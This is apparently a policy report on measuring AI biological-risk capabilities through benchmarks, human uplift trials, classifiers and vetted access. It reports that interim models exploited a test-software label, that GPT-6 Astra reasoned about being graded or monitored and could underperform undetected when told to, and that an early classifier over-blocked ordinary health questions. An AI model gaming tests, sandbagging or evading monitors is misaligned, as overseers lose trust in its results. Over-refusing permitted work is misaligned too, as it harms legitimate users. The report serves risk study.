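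In another SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. SecureBio reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. A version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards reached 83% in September. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.6 Sol only 69% on the six tasks that GPT-6 Astra attempted. The gain on those tasks was therefore 14 percentage points. Chan and colleagues say that studies of how much AI helps people also differ too much in format to be compared directly.

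Refusals make results harder to interpret here than in written tests. GPT-5.5 refused so many steps of a nine-task protein-design exercise that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Some answers began with a refusal but still contained part of a solution. Counting these answers as refusals would overstate how well the safeguards worked, while discarding them would lose evidence about the model's capability.

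OpenAI has begun trying tests that are closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it invents a method for a prediction problem and receives separate marks for accuracy and originality. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out with harmless organisms. Using unpublished results is an improvement, but 21 are too few for a precise score.

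SecureBio also has its own scientists question the models freely. Three of them, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours on GPT-5.5. In one exchange, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew of. A fixed list of questions would not have revealed this, but another group of experts might have asked different questions and formed a different impression.

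### Who does the testing

Developers have the best access to their own models. They can test every version for as long as they like and change the test when something goes wrong. But they also have a commercial interest in the result, so governments and nonprofits run their own tests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares models with PhD-level experts at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols. The institute, a government body founded in 2023, depends on developers for access to their models. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent. Those tests did not concern biology, but a short testing period limits biology tests in the same way.

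The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In 2024 its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. CAISI also draws on outside specialists. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists it among the organizations SecureBio works with, along with the European Union's AI Office and several developers.

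SecureBio asks developers for the version of a model they plan to release and for one without safeguards. It had eight days with GPT-5.5. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report four days before the public release. During testing, it found that an early version, with the external filters off, rarely refused a type of hazardous request that earlier models had always refused. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every such request, as the versions with full safeguards had done all along. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release. SecureBio found the problem because it had access to a version with some of the protection removed; the filters would have hidden it in the finished product.

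However, these testers are less independent of one another than they look. OpenAI's virology questions come from SecureBio, which also works with governments. Any flaw in the questions will affect both the developer's result and the outside tester's. Agreement between the two results is good evidence that both ran the test properly, but little evidence that the test measures the right thing.

Some models have no disclosed outside test in biology. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of the public evidence on an Anthropic model, found no sign that third parties had examined the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, although they had examined other risks. The review agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the specialized expertise needed for a novel weapon, but raised the concern that this judgment may have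 relied on fewer than ten human experts.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes a permanent system to replace such case-by-case arrangements. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws surprised officials in spring 2026. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department relented. SecureBio fears a similar scramble over biology, where it is less clear what officials should look for. A working software attack is itself the harm, but causing harm with biology still requires someone to obtain materials and do laboratory work, so SecureBio expects the danger to increase gradually, with no single clear threshold.

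It recommends three steps for the United States:

- Require independent biological tests of any model the government buys or uses, and give developers some protection from liability if they submit to testing and fix what it finds.
- Standardize the tests, so that a score means the same thing from one model to the next.
- Keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

The case for the first two steps is sound, although SecureBio would gain work from them. Companies now often decide what outsiders may test, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. Government purchasing is a practical way to change that without licensing every model. Standardization carries more risk than SecureBio acknowledges, because developers can tune their models to a fixed test and any flaw in it would affect everyone's results. Standard tests would also need regular replacement. SecureBio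 concedes that the proposal does not say who would declare that a model had become too dangerous or what should happen next.

### What high and low scores mean

A model that scores high on a troubleshooting test can often recognize the right explanation for a problem that someone else has described clearly. A beginner in the lab may miss the problem, describe it badly, or lack the skill to follow the model's advice. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that test scores do not establish an ability to complete experiments, and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Trials with human participants, the subject of the next section, test more directly whether the advice helps.

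SecureBio's scientists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, though its limited judgment meant that a person still had to direct the work. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to earn full marks on one hazardous design task, but SecureBio's reviewers doubted whether its solution would be efficient or reliable enough to use.

A flaw in a test can raise or lower a model's score. In one of OpenAI's older tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model learned this from a label in the test's software, which gave them an unfair advantage. The final version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0%. Picking one protein at random should succeed about a fifth of the time, so a score of zero probably reflects how the model approached the task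 more than what it knew about proteins. OpenAI has retired the test.

Tests also become saturated, which means that most strong models score about equally well and the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI is considering dropping two of the four tests in the table for this reason. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of scores partly to detect saturation, and has produced a second version of the VCT that makes it harder to find the right answers through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts do not account for its result. Saturation is a problem for governments because a new model may be considerably more dangerous than the last one without scoring any higher.

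Low scores need just as much care, because a test may understate what a model can do. Better instructions, more computing time or extra software can raise a score, and OpenAI calls its own scores a lower bound. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people had two to three hours for a design task, while the model had a fixed allowance of about $50 of computing. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They argued that Anthropic should either give the model more or show how its score changes as the allowance grows. Their objection matters because a low score was part of the case for treating the model as less dangerous. Anthropic had already decided that an earlier model, Mythos 5, fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

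A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra reasoning about how testers would grade or monitor it. The company found more signs of such recognition in the next model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing, but this does not show that it underperforms without being told to, in biology or elsewhere.

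Still, test recognition affects some results more than others. High capability scores remain informative, provided that the model hasn't seen the answers, because recognizing a test doesn't give a model the ability to answer correctly. Low scores and perfect refusal rates are less reassuring, because a model can deliberately give wrong answers in a test and might behave differently when it doesn't recognize the situation as one. Comparing test results with records of real use would help, as would tests that look more like ordinary work.

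### How to read a published result

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result influenced their decisions. A reader without a technical background can check much of this in a few minutes, starting with which version of the model the tester used and whether its safeguards were on.

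GPT-6 Astra has three published scores on the virology test. OpenAI reports a raw score of 55.8%, which counts refusals as wrong, and an adjusted score of 63.1%, which counts them as right. SecureBio reports 57.8%, which excludes refusals and comes from a version it received before release. All three are legitimate, but a comparison between models has to use the same kind of score for both. The software around the model also matters. SecureBio specifies that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54% on this test without Codex, OpenAI's program for running the model as an agent.

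The human baseline also needs checking, because "better than all experts" may refer to a few dozen people who each answered only some of the questions. On World-Class Biology, the one specialist who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. The experts' score must also cover the same questions as the model's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a virology result for the 107 questions that don't need an image and omits the other 172. The report discloses this, compares the model with experts' 21.1% on the text-only questions, and warns that the result does not describe performance on the full test. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed that the model could also interpret images of experiments.

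To judge a tester's independence, a reader needs to know who paid, who chose the methods and who could change the report. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from developers to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses the funding. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do noticeably worse on them than on the questions it shares, which would suggest that the shared questions had leaked into training data.

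SecureBio withholds hazardous information from its reports and promises to say whether the omission significantly affects the conclusions. A government that needs more than this assurance can ask a trusted testing body to examine the unpublished results. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers recommend the same arrangement for developers' own risk decisions, in which an outside assessor would see all the evidence, question the company and publish only a conclusion.

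## Controlled trials of people working with AI

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. In the published trials, AI greatly helped beginners answer difficult biology questions on a computer. It did not measurably help them finish work in a laboratory, but the main laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a sizable benefit.

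### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign some to use AI and others to use the internet alone. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in their access to AI, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to that access. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. The scorers don't know which group produced the work, so their expectations can't affect the marks. Participants can't be kept unaware of their group, because they can tell whether they have access to AI.

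*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several ways such a trial can go wrong. People in the internet group may secretly use AI, which makes the measured difference smaller. The developer may update the model halfway through, so early and late participants use different products. The word "uplift" also causes confusion. The research organization RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, while the AI Security Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which involves no human participants.

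### Planning exercises

The early trials asked people to write plans. In a study that RAND published in January 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 64% of such trials. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. An OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant, according to Chan and colleagues. Both studies tested models that are now outdated, and RAND's dated from summer 2023.

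Anthropic later gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic and six other developers in July 2025 and found no published trial from the other six.

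In a later, much larger trial run by Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 139 worked on biology. Some participants used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. The rest began with a search engine, and about half of them revised their plans with the model on a second day. At least two technical experts and two specialists in subjects such as terrorism scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

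The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if AI raised a score significantly, and by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the company retested it.

The biology result is reassuring, but the standard is strict, so a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Amazon was also testing its own model, although outside specialists helped to run the study. The scores are expert opinions about what would have happened, because nobody could ethically carry out the plans. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology cases, but its users' plans did not improve enough to meet the standard.

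Newer models have produced larger gains on written tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two trials with human participants. In one, on writing a virology protocol, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 when Mythos Preview worked as an agent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 for people using an earlier Claude model, though a protocol with four critical errors would presumably still fail.

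The AI Security Institute found a similar gain. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### Beginners and computer-based biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the virology test that developers use on their models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and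 compare their answers.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a little more than a threefold increase. The claim in the paper's abstract that participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end is a substantial benefit.

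On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison shows that these beginners could get good answers to virology questions, but not that they had virologists' expertise.

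AI did not help on one long virology task, where participants averaged 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

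The study has other weaknesses. The results on written questions depend mainly on the ten people in the first group. A few participants found test questions posted online, and the researchers could not rule out secret use of AI, although the participants had little reason to cheat. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues say these participants reported little difficulty, but the evidence is weaker than that because people don't mention every obstacle they meet.

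### The Active Site laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. In its trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks, including measuring liquids accurately, growing cells and assembling DNA (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Together, the tasks were a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

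Both groups could use ordinary websites and videos. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff mixed the two groups' samples together before measuring them, so the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome would be completion of three core tasks.

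| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| Estimate for a typical task, based on all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

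The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, with one fewer person succeeding, but did better on other measures. It grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of its members than of the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

These secondary results deserve less weight. The comparison of regular attenders excludes people who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. The researchers devised the combined estimate after seeing how few people had finished. Overall, AI probably helped people get further but didn't clearly help them finish. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and an AI industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Each had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

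According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute has also found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. But this is evidence of uplift only if fewer people succeed without one. In Active Site's trial, five people completed the core tasks without AI.

### What "no significant difference" means

In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 100 beginners succeed at a task with AI and 5 of 100 succeed without it, so the AI group has twice the success rate. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in more than a quarter of such trials. Researchers usually call a result significant only if this would happen less than 5% of the time, so they would report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.7 to 5.6, so the data are compatible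 with AI slightly hindering beginners and also with AI making them five times as likely to succeed.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group would detect this at best about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require more than 400 people in each group, because when success is rare, even a large trial has few successes to compare.

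Active Site's trial had less statistical power than planned. Its researchers expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate of the group without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners several times more successful, but poor evidence against a doubling.

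The result still surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw one another's estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

### Why computer-based and laboratory results diverge

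The two studies from early 2026 used models of the same generation, so newer AI cannot explain the gap between their results, and part of it must come from the work itself. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful work looks like. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, reported by Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found a similar pattern among professional researchers, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

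Beginners also get less from a model than it can provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology methods, while beginners using models scored 25%. A beginner may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

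The models' mistakes mattered too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, which implied a success rate of 21% and made it look as though most had failed at the bench.

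This weakens the claim that a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, at least for this task. The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since the people who planned correctly may also have been the most able. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and expect future trials to show more uplift. That is reasonable, but only a new trial can test whether better advice leads to more finished work.

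Some of the physical skills may also be easier to learn than policymakers assume. Active Site's researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on laboratory inexperience as protection. The trial supports this argument for basic skills but not for the full sequence of tasks, which more than 90% of both groups failed to complete.

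### What the trials leave out

Paid volunteers may behave differently from someone who intends harm. Active Site's participants were mostly Boston-area students who worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home. A determined person might work for years and recruit help, but would also have to find a laboratory and obtain materials without attracting attention. Active Site supplied both. The trial could therefore understate or overstate what AI would contribute to a real attempt.

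Trials of this size also miss rare successes. If AI enabled one beginner in a thousand to succeed who would otherwise have failed, there would be about a 93% chance that a group of 77 people included no such person. An effect this small would make no difference to most policies, but it could matter for a harm that a single person might cause.

The laboratory results also don't cover trained people. Chan and colleagues expect someone with basic university training in biology to benefit more than a complete beginner, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. One of the researchers behind the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls for work on trials with expert teams to begin now. Experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

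### How governments can use the results

The trials are most useful for deciding how much weight to give a model's test scores. If a model beats experts on written questions, a government can check whether people using a similar model also did better in a trial, and on which kinds of work. Developers have used trials to decide on safeguards. Amazon did so after its radiological result, and Zhang and colleagues say Anthropic's planning trials contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. A government cannot use the trials to estimate how likely an attack is.

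Trials are slow compared with model releases. METR counts four leading models launched while Active Site's trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. A finding that AI did not help goes out of date sooner than a finding that it did, because a newer model is more likely to gain an ability than to lose one. The main laboratory result therefore should not justify delaying a safeguard by itself. The internet group's results will stay useful longer, as a record of what beginners can do without AI.

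METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which a group of companies or governments could afford. Staff were the greater constraint, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, so it does not cover open-weight models.

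## Experience with safeguards and vetted access on general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models can act against misuse at several points, from choosing the training data to reporting a user to the authorities. Most of the evidence on how this works with real users comes from Anthropic's disclosures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Automatic filters kept some dangerous work away from Anthropic's strongest models, but they could not distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project when both involved the same science. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore now reserve some biological capabilities for users they have vetted.

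### Safeguards in the order in which they act

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that helped fund the Active Site trial, sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five types. The first four limit what a model can do, shape how it responds, detect and interrupt misuse, and control who has access. The fifth supports defenses outside the model, such as synthesis screening, to which developers can contribute information about threats. The Forum doesn't claim to know the best combination, because researchers are still measuring how well each safeguard works.

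Before training, developers can use keyword searches or a trained program to remove documents on, for example, weapons development from the text a model will learn from. Thorough filtering would also make the model worse at medicine, because knowledge of pathogens helps with vaccines. The model may still infer some of the missing material from harmless documents. Developers can also try to erase particular knowledge after training, but the Forum warns that this may be easy to reverse. Another approach, still experimental, is to teach the model plausible errors about dangerous procedures, though these could also mislead honest researchers.

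Next, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Trainers give it examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward the kinds of answers that human reviewers prefer. Sometimes another AI model does part of the reviewing, using written principles. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so developers add checks that run separately from the model.

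These checks are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and estimate whether they contain restricted content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write rules that separate restricted from permitted content, produce training examples from the rules, train the classifier, and check that it still flags harmful requests. As a safety margin, they also restrict some content that is very probably harmless. When the classifier for Claude Fable 5 flags something, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets an answer. This makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would be, so Anthropic can set the boundary more cautiously.

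Monitoring an account over days or weeks can reveal a worrying pattern in requests that look harmless one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of concerning activity from detection tools, staff, outside intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and adjusts its safeguards. Since at least 2025, Anthropic has also rewarded outsiders who report general weaknesses in its defenses, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked login details. The Forum concedes that it is hard to define abusive patterns without invading privacy or flagging innocent research.

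None of these checks would restrict someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists security against such theft among the protections for that model. Even if the weights are secure, a competitor can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributes unauthorized distillation campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese AI laboratories. The largest campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The company says that the copies don't inherit its safeguards, and that they can gain dangerous biological capabilities even when few of the exchanges concern biology. These claims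 rest on Anthropic's own research, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but they give governments a reason to ask about distillation as well as computer security.

Finally, besides closing an account, a developer can report it to authorities with powers the company lacks, such as the police, who can question the account's owner. Anthropic shares findings with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves much to its own judgment. DNA suppliers in the United States and Britain at least have official guidance on which police force to contact. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the September disclosures, Gounder (2026) stresses that the company acted voluntarily and sees no legal guardrails behind its actions.

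### Vetted access

A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may type the same request, and even a better classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone. Vetted access adds information about the user, so an AI developer can restrict a capability for the public and still offer it to scientists.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for organizations it has vetted. The arrangement began in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Life scientists now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them more permissive biology safeguards on Mythos and several other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30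 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is also preparing a system to monitor data that customers store themselves, for organizations that can't let a supplier keep their records.

Published scores suggest that the public version, Fable 5.2, loses little performance outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, it scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic gives only a Mythos score for protein design, which is much closer to the restricted work, so how much performance Fable loses there is unknown.

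OpenAI has a separate family of models for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI opened it to business customers in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have internal controls against misuse, and use a secure system that only approved users can enter.

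OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the steps for getting access. An authorized representative of the organization applies, explaining the research and intended use, and OpenAI verifies the organization. After approval, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorizes activation, and the organization gives access to individual users. They may use the model only for internal work, so the organization cannot build it into a product for outsiders. Approval of one university laboratory doesn't extend to the university's other laboratories.

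| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Cybersecurity and life sciences research | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature and analyzing data | Frontier biological research |
| Model | Same underlying model as Fable 5.2 | Rosalind 5.5 | Research versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 |
| Checks | Vetting of the organization | Verification of the organization and review of its intended use | The same, with additional review for Discovery customers who want to move up |
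| Supervision | 30 days of data kept by default for safety monitoring | Stricter monitoring than Research | Less strict monitoring than Discovery |

OpenAI monitors the Research tier less strictly even though it gives access to more capabilities. This makes sense if the review has already screened out most people who might misuse the model. But reviewing an organization cannot rule out a dishonest employee, who would have a more capable model and less supervision at this tier. Monitoring this tier more closely would be safer, and its customers might not object much, since they have already accepted a long application.

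Vetting is also better at confirming that an organization is real than at establishing what its work is for. Since at least 2025, Anthropic has manually checked whether users exempted from its classifiers belong to a legitimate organization, comply with its policies and protect their information well. A state laboratory might meet all three criteria. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons program, Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could have honestly answered every question about intended use. In these cases, a developer needs to know about the institution and its funders, and a government may know more about them.

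Eligibility also depends on where a scientist works. A laboratory at an American university can apply to OpenAI through an academic plan, while a university elsewhere needs a business or enterprise agreement. After a suspension in 2026, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, with the US government's approval. A foreign health agency that relies on such a model could lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

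### What Anthropic found in real use

The five biological cases in the September report involved people trying to get around the company's access rules, and how well the safeguards worked against them varied widely.

In one case, the classifier blocked all the requests that first drew attention. Investigators looked further and found a service that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the service and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies, but the operator returned within days. Some of the work that Claude would have refused went to a competitor's model.

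In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical.

The classifiers largely permitted the work in the remaining three cases. In one, a model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and this kind of research also has medical uses. Anthropic banned the accounts in two of the three cases for breaking its rules on which regions may use Claude. The same researchers might have kept their accounts if they had worked in a permitted country.

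Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It also searched a month of use linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some stood out as dual-use.

The case of the researcher confined to weaker models is the best available evidence that a safeguard reduced the help someone obtained, but the size of the reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders haven't seen the messages. The other service's return within days is good evidence that a ban alone does little against an organized group. Blocking its requests was still useful because the blocks alerted investigators to a much larger operation, which they would have missed if nobody had read the filter's alerts.

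### Why the disclosed cases do not give a misuse rate

The September report cannot be used to calculate a misuse rate, because it gives neither the number of users or requests involved in misuse nor the total number. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical. It cannot count misuse it failed to detect, and where intent is unclear, it cannot be sure that what it detected was misuse. The cases are also not a consistent unit for counting, since one concerns a single researcher and another a service with many customers.

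The figure of 35 research efforts can't be generalized to all users, even though it covers a fixed period and so looks more like a rate. Anthropic searched activity linked to particular institutions, and most of what it found was innocent.

Case counts also rise when a company investigates more. A developer that has disclosed no cases may have well-behaved users or few investigators. According to Anthropic, no other company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. If governments or customers held the five disclosed cases against the company, others would have a reason not to disclose their own.

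A random sample would be a better basis for a rate. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen biology conversations and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations involved any. But if there were a million conversations in total, almost 1,000 could still involve misuse. The estimate would also depend on reviewers recognizing misuse, which Anthropic's own investigators found difficult. Sampling is therefore useful for checking how often classifiers block innocent people, which is common enough to measure, but much less useful for counting would-be weapons makers.

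### Blocked research and prevented harm

Refusals of legitimate work have only recently become a serious complaint. The protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were narrow, and few participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial of that year's models mentioned trouble with safeguards. But Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about everyday health. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that their questions would go to an earlier model.

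Anthropic replied that it had made the choice knowingly. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. In August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the change a careful bet.

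If the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology questions, the new one would divert about 150. That is a large improvement for someone trying to understand a blood test, but a smaller one for professional biologists, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure measures only how much less the classifier intervenes. Anthropic says the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security.

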